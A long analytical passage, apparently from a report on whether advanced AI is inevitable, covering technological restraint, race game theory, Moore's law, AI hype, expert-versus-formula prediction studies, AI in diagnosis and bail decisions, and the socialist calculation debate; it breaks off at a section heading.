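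These cases show that an invention rarely depends on one person. If Bell had given up, Gray or someone else would probably have produced a telephone soon afterwards. They are weaker evidence of what a whole society can refuse, because the rival inventors worked in economies that rewarded the same inventions. A list of multiple discoveries also leaves out every technology that nobody pursued.

Barnett and colleagues also argue that isolated civilisations develop in similar ways. The Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigated farming, street grids, currency and professional armies when they met in 1519. But the wheel, which the essay also lists as a common invention, is a poor example. Drago notes that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport. Some historians blame a lack of suitable animals. Drago replies that people could have pushed carts by hand, and that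 the Incas had llamas but loaded goods onto the animals' backs.

Such cases refute the claim that societies always adopt a useful technology soon after it becomes possible. A determinist can still argue that the better technology wins eventually, since wheeled vehicles did reach Mexico. Drago answers that no evidence could count against a prediction without a time limit. *No True Scotland*, an essay on premodern societies whose technologies diverged, argues that the number of workable paths may be limited but is larger than people tend to assume.

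The history of AI has depended on both available computing power and people's choices. Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later. The gap was short, but Drago considers several of the decisions that came before it far from inevitable. Google published the transformer design instead of keeping it secret, and donors who expected no return funded OpenAI. Drago thinks such choices brought general AI decades closer, though nobody can observe how quickly others would have taken the same steps.

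### Technologies that people slowed or redirected

Determinists and their critics both cite nuclear weapons. Barnett and colleagues consider these weapons the true test of human control, because nothing else matches their power and many countries built them despite efforts to limit their spread. The researcher Matthijs Maas is less gloomy in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). He counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, and finds that they abandoned most of them.

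Both descriptions are accurate, because restraint limited how many countries have nuclear weapons but did not prevent the weapons from existing. An intelligence explosion might need only one successful developer, so the same degree of restraint would not be enough to prevent it.

Maas collects many other cases. Treaties ended the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam War era, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust. Some delays were unintended. English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Early funding and hardware favoured AI based on explicit symbols and rules, which may have held back neural networks by decades.

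*Incentivized technologies not pursued*, a list by the research group AI Impacts, also includes geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. It estimates that by mid-century, countries and organisations will be forgoing between one and ten trillion dollars in value a year by not pursuing it.

Barnett and colleagues counter these successes with examples of failure. Catholic monarchies could not contain the printing press, smugglers got around Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery, and American controls on encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s. They accept human cloning as an apparent exception, but argue that cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage, so one generation of restraint proves little.

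Neither list can yield a success rate, because nobody has a complete record of the technologies people considered. Maas argues that people mostly err by underestimating how often technologies are abandoned, because new weapons and failed treaties are famous while unbuilt machines get little attention. Later observers also assume that these machines would never have worked. Some probably would not have, and Maas acknowledges that the reasons for abandoning a project are often hard to establish.

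People can also redirect a technology by making a substitute for it. Drago's main example is renewable energy, which governments and investors supported for years while it was too expensive to compete with fossil fuels. Its costs fell as production grew. This weakens the distinction between technologies with and without substitutes, because people can create a substitute where none exists.

Drago hopes for something similar in AI, where narrow expert systems and assistants that serve individual users would compete against systems that replace workers. He admits he cannot guarantee it will work. Part of his case also rested on how poor autonomous agents were in 2025, and Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is now completed by AI have weakened that part.

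Maas does not expect AI development to be easy to restrain. Past projects were easier to abandon when they took a long time to produce anything profitable, when one institution controlled them or when the public disliked them. AI earns money at every stage, and many companies and countries develop it.

### Competition

The race argument assumes only that anyone who stops will lose to someone who continues, not that inventions must come in a fixed order. Barnett and colleagues apply it to countries, arguing that any nation that refuses advanced AI will fall far behind. Maas divides the argument into two claims, that one developer's restraint may just leave development to a less careful rival, and that a joint agreement would be hard to negotiate, monitor and enforce.

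A simple game shows what the argument can establish. Two developers each choose whether to race or hold back, and the table gives one developer's payoffs in invented units. In the first version, a developer who races while the other holds back wins a prize. In the second, racing alone is dangerous even for the winner, because a developer in a hurry may lose control of the system.

| Choices | Racing alone wins a prize | Racing alone is dangerous |
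|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| This developer races alone | 4 | 2 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| Only the other developer races | 0 | 0 |

If racing alone wins a prize, each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does. A developer who races receives 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. Both therefore race and receive 1, although each would have received 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. An enforceable agreement can change the result. A fine of 2 for racing lowers its payoffs to 2 and −1, so holding back, with payoffs of 3 and 0, becomes the better choice in both cases.

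If racing alone is dangerous, the best choice depends on what each developer expects the other to do. Let p be the probability that the other developer races. Holding back is worth 3(1 − p) on average, and racing is worth 2(1 − p) + p, or 2 − p. Holding back is better when p is below one half. A developer who comes to believe that a race is inevitable will therefore join it and help cause it.

Real races have more than two participants, who disagree about the danger and can hide what they are doing, which makes agreement harder. The race argument gives good reason to think that no single company can stop the race by withdrawing, but it does not prove inevitability. Whether companies and governments could stop it together depends on whether they can check and enforce an agreement. Kulveit, a critic of the Mechanize essay, argues that humanity is not a well-coordinated agent today, but that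 its ability to act together can grow.

### The unbroken trend

Kurzweil offers the best-known version of the trend argument. As Fisher and Severini explain, he accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, growing exponentially and then levelling off. But he argues that a new technology takes over whenever the previous one levels off, so the series keeps growing exponentially. He extends this pattern back to the Big Bang and calls the singularity humanity's destiny.

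Theodore Modis, a forecaster whose research supplied much of Kurzweil's data, thinks the whole series is the middle of a larger S-curve. Early data cannot easily settle the dispute, because the difference between exponential growth and an S-curve becomes obvious only after growth in the S-curve has begun to slow. Suppose one quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year, while another starts at 1 and grows almost as fast at first but can never exceed 1,000. After five years they stand at 32 and about 31, after ten at 1,024 and about 506, and after fifteen at 32,768 and about 970.

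Extrapolation has produced forecasts that were too high and others that were too low. In the early twentieth century, the American historian Henry Adams concluded from the doubling rate of coal extraction that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use in the early 2000s and expected it to level off at about 72% of people, but it later passed 90% in the United States.

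Fisher and Severini conclude that disputes about AI's future are largely disputes about history. They identify three questions that every position must answer, openly or not. The first is whether intelligence can exist outside biology, and whether people could recognise it. The second is how far back and how far ahead a forecaster may reasonably look. The third is whether innovations will come faster than the bottlenecks that slow them, keep pace with them or fall behind. Growth leads to a singularity only if innovations come faster. In their view, science cannot prove any of the answers.

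This is a fair criticism of trends that run from the Big Bang to the 2040s, but it goes too far when applied to forecasts over a few years. Researchers can measure how much AI research is already automated and how quickly machines' abilities grow, and those measurements do not depend on whether machines have genuine intelligence. History matters more for judging whether people could stop the process, because no laboratory test can answer that question.

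### Moore's law as an industry timetable

Mollick (2006) shows in *Establishing Moore's Law* that Moore's law, the main model for Kurzweil's trend, was a series of different predictions, although it looks like a regularity that continues by itself. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, expected the number of components on a chip to double every year for at least ten years. In 1975 he changed the future rate to a doubling every two years. Popular accounts often give a doubling time of eighteen months, but Mollick calculates about 26 months for memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s.

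The data were selective as well. Moore's 1975 graph included no chips from 1965 to 1968 because he plotted only those close to the highest complexity manufacturers could achieve. His colleague Robert Noyce reused the graph in popular articles without explaining how the chips had been chosen, which made progress look smoother than it had been.

The forecast later became a target. The historian Cyrus Mody explains why in IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*. Chipmaking has many interdependent steps, and different firms supply the machines and materials for each. A firm that develops a new etching tool needs to know years in advance what the other tools will be able to do. Moore's law gave these firms a common timetable. The National Research Council's *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004) describes how hundreds of scientists and engineers worked out a national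 roadmap of technical requirements for the next fifteen years.

Historians disagree about how deliberate this was. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020) presents the law as a tool that Moore designed to drive innovation, sell chips and beat competitors. Moore, however, told Mollick that he did not think anyone planned a business around his 1975 forecast. The two accounts are easier to reconcile for the later period, when Intel promoted the law and helped establish the roadmaps.

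Setting a timetable does not overcome every physical obstacle. In 1975 Moore expected a new kind of memory, the charge-coupled device, to be widely available by the end of the decade. It failed because natural background radiation disturbed it, and chip complexity grew more slowly than he had forecast. Kevin Kelly, a former Wired editor, goes further and argues that the properties of the materials set the pace of Moore's law, so people can do little to change it. But chip factories also need funding, and Mody notes that the law would have stopped if the economy had collapsed or the market for chips had disappeared.

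Mody also describes how a shared forecast can feel inevitable. Executives keep to the timetable because they believe their partners and competitors will. Each experiences the law as an outside force, although it holds only because they all act on it.

### Promises, money and staff

Sociologists have studied this effect in many fields. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, argue that promises give new technologies momentum, especially when investors must keep paying before anyone has shown that a product is useful. Nerlich (2017) explains that scholars in this tradition call expectations "performative" because a picture of the future leads people to invest, which helps bring that future about. Other kinds of predictions can also change what they predict, because people react to them.

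AI that surpasses people fits this description well, since it has attracted enormous investment before existing. Fisher and Severini argue that if such AI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was inevitable. A forecast that comes true this way is correct, but that does not show that the outcome was independent of people's choices.

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (December 2025), O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, asks who gains from the belief that superintelligence is coming. He describes a "manufacture of inevitability", in which talk of imminent superintelligence brings companies capital and high valuations and lets their leaders present themselves as the only people able to manage the danger. He argues that researchers move to where the money is, other kinds of AI lose funding, and governments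 hesitate to regulate companies they regard as national champions. If the promised breakthroughs do not come, he expects the public to bear much of the cost.

O'Sullivan also observes that, since the mid-twentieth century, experts have promised human-level AI within about two decades. He thinks this range is convenient because it is near enough to justify investment but too distant for anyone to be held to account. That criticism applies less to forecasts that name 2027, because people will soon be able to check them.

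His account explains why executives might exaggerate, but their claims could still be true. It also explains some warnings better than others. A company may benefit if people believe that only it can build a dangerous technology safely, but not if the same warnings lead legislators to propose banning the product.

### The religious reading

Other critics compare the singularity with religious prophecy. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), religion scholar Robert Geraci argued that popular writing on AI shares the structure of Jewish and Christian apocalyptic texts. In both, people feel alienated from the present world and expect to live in purified bodies in a transformed one. Fisher and Severini report that Kurzweil answered "Not yet" when a documentary-maker asked him whether God exists.

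The usual reply is that an idea's origin does not settle whether it is true. A prediction can resemble a prophecy and still have good evidence behind it. Some critics accept this. Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues argued in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* (2012) that believers rely on faith, but did not conclude that the singularity would never come.

The comparison still helps identify claims that go beyond the evidence. Measurements of AI research now give people reasons other than faith to take an intelligence explosion seriously. But they do not support the idea that the universe is heading towards a purpose, and Fisher and Severini argue that absolute certainty about the outcome still requires a kind of faith in technology.

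### Restraint and racing in 2026

Events in 2026 offer evidence for both sides. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model because the model fell short of company standards in tests of whether it behaves as intended, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026). Contrary to a strict version of the race argument, a leading company held back a product while its competitors carried on. But OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the decision delayed its next model by weeks.

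Governments have also become involved. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The agreement implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the companies signed in September. The commitments are voluntary, and safety teams and auditors do not by themselves limit how capable AI may become.

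Proposals in Congress go much further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development. Reason magazine reported in November that Casar also wants a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, which would target the feedback loop directly. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), a separate draft, the SAFE AI Act, would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. None of these proposals has become law.

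The race has continued. In February, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous. The Center for AI Safety publicly criticised this decision in November. The next day, Anthropic raised about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press. Investment on that scale makes a pause more expensive and gives shareholders a reason to oppose one. The United States has not yet tried a binding limit, so the investment does not show that one would fail.

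## The case that human judgement is costly and error-prone

The third premise of the combined argument is that human judgement is costly and error-prone. Psychologists have compared experts with simple formulas since before AI was a field, and the formulas have usually done at least as well.

### Experts against formulas

In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the American psychologist Paul Meehl distinguished two ways of turning facts about a person into a forecast. In clinical prediction, an expert weighs the facts informally and perhaps discusses them with colleagues. In mechanical prediction, a fixed rule or formula combines the facts, so everyone who applies it to the same facts gets the same answer. Meehl collected about twenty studies that had used both methods to predict outcomes such as grades and parole violations. In nearly all of them, the formula did at least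 as well as the experts. Meehl practised psychotherapy himself, and *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of his work, praises his analysis of clinical reasoning as even-handed.

Almost half a century later, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. By one way of counting, formulas were clearly more accurate in 63 studies, experts were clearly more accurate in 8, and the two were roughly equal in the other 65. Experts therefore did as well or better in 54% of the studies, but rarely did much better. Meehl later put the share of studies in which experts did better at no more than 5%, in a passage that Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, though 8 out of 136 is nearly 6%.

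The many ties also support using formulas. When a formula predicts as well as an expert, it is usually the better choice because it costs almost nothing to use once built. The philosophers Bishop and Trout draw the strongest conclusion, arguing that experts facing high-stakes judgements should sometimes ignore most of the evidence and accept the result of a formula that a bright eight-year-old could work out.

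### Why crude formulas work

The psychologist Robyn Dawes explained in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) why even crude formulas work. In one example, he compared the ratings that an admissions committee gave graduate students in psychology at the University of Oregon with the ratings their teachers gave them some years later. The correlation was 0.19, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A formula that used only test scores, earlier grades and the selectivity of the student's college reached 0.38. When Dawes gave these three factors equal weight instead of calculating the best weights, the correlation rose to 0.48. The committee's result is the least certain of the three correlations because it is based on only 23 students.

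Few people can reliably add facts measured in different units in their heads. They must first convert each fact into its distance from the average, measured in standard deviations (the typical spread). Suppose test scores average 700 with a standard deviation of 50, and grades average 3.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. An applicant with 750 and 3.3 is one standard deviation above average on the test and one below on grades, for a total of 0. An applicant with 680 and 3.7 is 0.4 below and 1 above, for a total of 0.6, and so ranks higher.

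Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan compared several methods on the same data. For each problem, they also built 10,000 formulas with random weights, fixing only whether each fact raised or lowered the prediction. The table gives the correlation between each method's predictions and the outcomes. "Fitted weights" were chosen to best match one set of cases, then tested on others.

| Outcome | People | Model of the people's judgements | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
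|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, judged by psychologists | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later teacher ratings, judged by Oregon's committee | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Random weights can do this well because the exact weights matter little. If two unrelated facts, X and Y, are measured on the same scale, the results of X + 2Y and 2X + Y still have a correlation of 0.8. Fitted weights also pick up chance patterns in small samples. Dawes recommends at least 15 or 20 cases for each fact in the formula. Equal weights predicted better in the grades data, which had 90 students and ten facts, but fitted weights predicted much better in the psychiatric data, which had 861 patients and eleven facts.

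These formulas still depend on people to decide which facts matter and whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. Dawes thinks experts are good at this but bad at combining the facts. In a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, doctors examined tissue samples, recorded what they saw and gave each patient an overall rating of severity. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that used the features the same doctors had recorded did predict survival.

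When critics said that better experts would have beaten the formulas, Dawes replied that they had had 25 years to find such experts. In the psychiatric study, only 5 of 29 psychologists did better than a formula with equal weights, and none did better than one with fitted weights. Bank loan officers came closest. Asked which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years, they were right about 74% of the time, slightly more often than models of their own judgements. But the ratio of a firm's assets to its liabilities alone classified 80% correctly.

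A better objection is that the formulas were not very accurate either. When Dawes reported correlations of about 0.4 for a formula and 0.2 for a committee, a dean answered, "Twice nothing is nothing." Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in outcomes that a prediction accounts for, so the formula accounted for 16% and the committee for 4%. Dawes thought 16% was worth having and doubted that anyone could predict the rest. These results support replacing the committee's ranking with a formula, but a formula that leaves 84% of the variation unexplained is far from calculating a student's future.

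### Noise

In Dawes's table, models of people's judgements outperformed the people themselves every time, although they were built only from those people's decisions. Dawes's explanation is that such a model keeps a person's general policy and drops the variation from case to case, which may come from mood, tiredness or an irrelevant detail.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and the lawyer Cass Sunstein call this kind of unwanted variation "noise". In their 2021 book *Noise*, they describe a study at an insurance company. Underwriters independently set premiums for the same cases, and claims adjusters independently estimated the cost of the same claims. Executives expected two colleagues to differ by about 10%. The typical difference was 55% for underwriters and 43% for adjusters. With a 55% difference, if one underwriter set a premium of $9,500, another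 would set one of about $16,700.

Bias is the average error, and noise is the spread of the errors around that average. Statisticians often measure overall error by squaring each error and taking the mean, which counts large mistakes heavily. Write each error as b + d, where b is the bias and d is the deviation in that particular case. The square is b² + 2bd + d². Because the deviations average to zero, the middle term disappears, which leaves

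mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose two people estimate the length of a job in days. One is 7 days too high and the other 1 day too low. Their bias is 3 and their noise is 4, so the mean squared error is 9 + 16 = 25. Removing only the noise would leave both estimates 3 days too high and cut the error to 9, while removing only the bias would cut it to 16. In this example, making people consistent reduces the error more than correcting their average does, and their inconsistency can be detected without knowing the right answer.

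A fixed formula has no noise, because the same facts always produce the same result. It can still have more bias than the people it replaces. With a bias of 6, its mean squared error would be 36, worse than the original 25. Averaging several people's independent judgements of the same case also reduces noise. The average of four people with the bias and noise above would have a mean squared error of 9 + 16/4 = 13. An organisation can therefore reduce noise without an algorithm, but it has to pay four people to judge each case.

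This argument applies less well to current AI systems than to Dawes's formulas. A language model can give different answers to the same question, or change its answer when someone rewords the question. When many organisations use the same model, they may also share its bias, so that errors that used to vary between offices all go in the same direction.

### Bail decisions and missing outcomes

American judges must decide quickly whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues studied decisions made in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Under New York law, judges were supposed to consider only the risk that the defendant would not return to court. The researchers trained an algorithm to predict this risk from the charge and the defendant's record and age. Judges had released almost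 half of the defendants the algorithm ranked as the riskiest 1%, and 56% of those released failed to appear.

Kleinberg and colleagues then simulated letting the algorithm decide whom to jail. It could have cut crime, which here mainly means failing to appear in court, by up to 24.7% while jailing as many people as the judges did. Alternatively, it could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime.

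These are simulations because of a problem called selective labels. Researchers know what released defendants did, but not what jailed defendants would have done. Suppose two men have identical records, and the judge jails one of them after he shouts threats in the courtroom. An algorithm that uses only the records is trained on what the released man did, and may wrongly predict that the jailed man would have been just as safe. Dawes noticed the same gap in student admissions, since universities never learn how the applicants they reject would have done.

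Kleinberg and colleagues found a partial way round this problem. Some judges release many more people than others, and the courts assign cases to them more or less at random. The researchers took the defendants released by lenient judges, whose later behaviour was known, and let the algorithm choose which of them to jail until its overall jailing rate matched that of a stricter judge. The algorithm chose better than the strict judges did. This is good evidence that judges were ranking risks badly, but the headline figures also depend on estimates for people whom even lenient judges jailed.

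Another study from the same year was less favourable to algorithms. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would commit another crime. They recruited people online, most of whom presumably knew nothing about criminal justice, gave them seven facts about each defendant from a set of real cases in Broward County, Florida, and asked them to make the same prediction. Individuals were right about 62% of the time on average, COMPAS 65%, and a majority vote of twenty people 67%. A formula that used only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions did as well as COMPAS, which could use up to 137 pieces of information.

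Dressel and Farid's result is evidence against the common assumption that an expensive algorithm must be more accurate than untrained people. It gives less support to human judgement, because the researchers had already selected the useful facts and presented them clearly. The participants also learned after each case whether they had been right. Judges seldom get such feedback, and when Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment without it in 2020, people were less accurate than the algorithm.

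### Diagnosis in 2026

The formulas in Meehl's and Dawes's studies needed people to collect and record the facts. Newer systems do part of this work themselves. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that asks questions, orders tests and revises its diagnosis as it gets the results. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier version of the research, describes how Microsoft's researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step encounters. The system or the doctor starts with little information and must decide what to ask, which tests to order and when to commit to a diagnosis.

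According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of the complex benchmark cases. Doctors correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

Deciding what to ask next takes much more than adding up facts that someone else has chosen, and Dawes regarded it as part of the special skill of experts. But the doctors in the study worked alone, whereas a hospital would normally bring in specialists for a case this hard. The patients were simulated, and each had a known diagnosis. The study therefore shows that the system can find a diagnosis from the information in a written case, not that patients would live longer. Microsoft plans to test the system with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess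 Medical Center in Boston, where researchers will compare its assessments with doctors'.

The gap was smaller in a study that used emergency department records. Researchers gave the patients' profiles and histories to o1, a model OpenAI released in 2024. It reached a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, against 55% for doctors, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), a summary for doctors, recommends such models for second opinions until researchers have tested them on new patients.

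In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published the full results of a Swedish breast cancer screening trial in *The Lancet*. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI scored each image for risk. One radiologist then read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones, guided by the AI's marks. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening, and produced no more false alarms.

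Random assignment makes it very likely that the new procedure caused the difference, which no comparison on old cases can establish. Cancers that appeared between screenings were also 12% less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance. Those cancers matter because they tend to be more dangerous, whereas some of the additional cancers found at screening might never have harmed anyone. The trial compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who did not, and a person read every image in both groups, so it did not test AI against radiologists.

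### Broken legs and joint decisions

The Swedish arrangement is attractive because people sometimes have relevant information that a machine lacks. In Meehl's standard example, a formula predicts with 90% confidence that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore the formula. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are too rare, even though one is decisive when it occurs.

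People see too many exceptions to a formula's predictions. Writing in *Science* in 1989, Dawes, Meehl and the psychologist David Faust reported that experts who could overrule a formula usually did worse than the formula alone, because they made more bad exceptions than good ones. Dawes had watched a hospital in Ann Arbor abandon a formula for psychiatric diagnosis because it made obvious errors. Nobody had found a clinician who made fewer errors overall, but the formula's errors were easier to notice.

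Some people recognise real exceptions. In a 2023 study of American bail judges who could overrule an algorithm, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, while the other 10% did better. Letting every judge overrule the algorithm would therefore make decisions worse on average, but so would taking that right away from the best judges. To avoid both, a court would have to record how each judge's exceptions turned out.

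Experiments with AI show a similar pattern. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments in a 2024 meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour*. People working with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than either people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, while content-creation tasks showed gains. Combining the two tended to help where people were better than the AI and to hurt where the AI was better.

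In an invented example, an AI gets 90 of 100 cases right and a doctor gets 70. The doctor has the right answer in 5 of the 10 cases the AI gets wrong, so a perfect partnership would get 95 right. But the doctor can't tell which cases those are, and overrules the AI 20 times, 5 times rightly and 15 times wrongly. Together they get 80 right, more than the doctor alone but fewer than the AI alone.

Ethan Goh and colleagues tested the diagnostic reasoning of 50 doctors in a 2024 trial. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76%, and those with ordinary reference works scored 74%. GPT-4 by itself scored about 90%. The doctors had no training in how to use the model, and training or a better-designed system might have helped them more.

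The mammography trial suggests that it matters how the work is divided between people and AI. The AI determined how much attention radiologists gave each image, and the radiologists made the final decision without having to contest the AI's assessment every time. Since no group had its images read by AI alone, the trial can't show whether the radiologists made the results better or worse than the AI's own would have been. As AI systems improve, there will be fewer cases in which a person's correction helps, and people will have to identify those cases more accurately for their involvement to improve the results.

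### What judgement costs

Cost is a separate argument, because a method can be cheaper without being more accurate. The clearest saving comes from the Swedish trial, where AI reduced the number of readings by 44%. In 2023, Kristina Lång and colleagues published interim results from 80,000 women, which showed a difference of about 37,000 readings. At 50 readings an hour, this would save roughly 740 hours of a radiologist's time. The estimate excludes the cost of the software and of following up additional findings.

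An executive at the insurance company in Kahneman and colleagues' study estimated that inconsistent judgement, or noise, cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars a year, since high quotes drive customers away and low ones lose money on claims. The estimate was not audited.

In Microsoft's study, a version of MAI-DxO designed to save money diagnosed 81% of the difficult cases correctly, at less than half the estimated cost of the systems it was compared with. EconoTimes points out that these costs come from the simulation, not from hospital accounts.

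Savings of this kind shrink when someone has to check the machine's work. Let H be the time a person needs to handle a case, C the time needed to check the machine's answer, q the additional share of cases in which a serious error gets through, and L the time lost to each such error. The average saving per case is then

H − C − qL

If a person takes 10 minutes to handle a case and checking the machine's work takes 4, the machine seems to save 6 minutes per case. But if it lets through serious errors in an extra 5% of cases, and each takes two hours to fix, the repairs add an average of 6 minutes per case and cancel the saving. If the machine makes fewer serious errors than the person, the saving is larger than it first appeared. Whether the same software is worth using can therefore vary from office to office.

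Some errors do harm that can't be measured in minutes. A defendant jailed by mistake may lose a job or a home, and that loss does not appear in the court's budget. An organisation that counts only its own costs will therefore underestimate the harm caused by errors, whether people or machines make them.

People may also lose the skills they need for checking. In Edge's *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett accepts that doctors have a moral duty to use a machine that diagnoses better than they do. He sees nothing wrong with handing over mental drudgery, provided people do not overestimate the machine and still keep up their own skills. A 2025 Polish study suggests that keeping up those skills is hard. After doctors at four centres began using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies, they found growths in 22% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28%.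 The study only compared results before and after AI was introduced, so other changes may have contributed.

### Decisions without a scorecard

All this evidence comes from repeated decisions with a record of earlier cases and an outcome that everyone accepts as the test. For such decisions, the third premise is well supported, and so is the unstated assumption that algorithms often make fewer errors than people at the same task. Many decisions in government and business are of this kind, including large numbers of routine ones about loans, claims and scans.

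Some decisions do not come with a record of comparable cases and outcomes. A government considering whether to join a currency union has one case, no control group and no agreement on what would count as success. Nobody can calculate a correlation for such decisions, so the studies do not show whether people make them well or badly. Dawes would have asked defenders of human judgement for evidence, and pointed out that experts who rarely learn how their decisions turned out have little chance to improve. Advocates of algorithms have the same problem, because they cannot train or test a formula without outcomes. Even where records exist, some outcomes, such as the course of a person's life, are hard for anyone to predict, and a recorded outcome may be the wrong thing to aim at.

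The experiments also test only part of what the combined argument means by judgement, which includes deciding what a case is and what matters in it. Most of them start after someone has made those decisions. MAI-DxO goes further by choosing which questions to ask, but Microsoft still told it to find a diagnosis. METR's results suggest that the more open-ended part of the work is still harder for machines.

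Dawes describes a case in which people and a formula divided the work differently. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new bullet that would stop an attacker more reliably, and civil liberties groups objected that it would cause worse injuries. Each side brought in ballistics experts to argue for or against particular bullets. The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman instead asked the policymakers what a bullet should and should not do, which led to three criteria: stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and avoiding harm to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on each criterion without discussing policy.

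Denver's policymakers could not agree on how much each criterion for choosing a bullet should count, so Hammond and Adelman proposed equal weights. The bullet chosen with this formula stopped attackers better than the old one and was less likely to injure people, and the city council accepted it. Dawes could test equal weights for predicting student grades against the grades students later earned, but no later event could show how much an attacker's injuries should count against an officer's safety. The equal weights in Denver were kept because everyone involved agreed to them.

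## Collecting the knowledge a planner needs

The fourth premise of the combined argument is that society is computable. A planner must first collect the facts to compute with, and economists have argued for about a century over whether any authority could do this. Their dispute, the socialist calculation debate, is about central planning, in which one authority, rather than many separate decision-makers, decides what an economy produces.

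### Prices for steel and machines

After the First World War, the economist Otto Neurath argued that the war had shown governments could plan a complex economy, perhaps without money. The economist Lynne Kiesling recounts this in Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation*. Ludwig von Mises, Neurath's colleague in Vienna, replied in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920) that without markets officials could not work out the cheapest way to produce anything.

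Mises imagined a state that owns every factory, machine and raw material. People could still exchange the consumer goods they received. If one cigar traded for five cigarettes, officials would learn how much people valued each. But nobody would buy or sell steel or machines, so these would have no prices. Mises thought officials could easily decide that they preferred 1,000 hectolitres of wine to 500 of oil, but would find it hard to choose how to produce things, for example whether to get energy from a river or a coal mine.

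Suppose a workshop can make a boiler from two tonnes of steel and 10 hours of labour, or from one tonne and 30 hours. If a tonne of steel is worth 15 hours of labour, the first method uses the equivalent of 40 hours and the second 45. If a tonne is worth 25 hours, the first uses 60 and the second only 55. An engineer who knows both methods perfectly still can't choose between them without knowing what the steel is worth to its other users. Faster computers therefore help only with what Kiesling calls computation, which starts from given numbers, and not with what she calls economic calculation, which needs prices that reflect what people are willing to give up.

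In *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (1936), the Polish economist Oskar Lange proposed a way to find such prices without private owners. In his scheme, as the 1990 introduction to Mises's essay describes it, a central board announces a price for every input. Managers of state factories choose the cheapest method at those prices and expand production until the cost of one more unit equals its price. The board raises the price of steel if they order more than there is, and lowers it if steel piles up. At a price of 20, for example, factories might order 1,200 tonnes when only 1,000 are available. At 25 they might order 950, so the right price lies in between. Lange later suggested that a computer could do this work.

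Lange's board does not need to know why a factory needs steel or how it makes boilers, because the managers use that knowledge themselves. This is a good answer to the claim that only private owners can produce meaningful prices, but it relies on managers to follow the rules even though they have no stake in the result.

### Scattered knowledge

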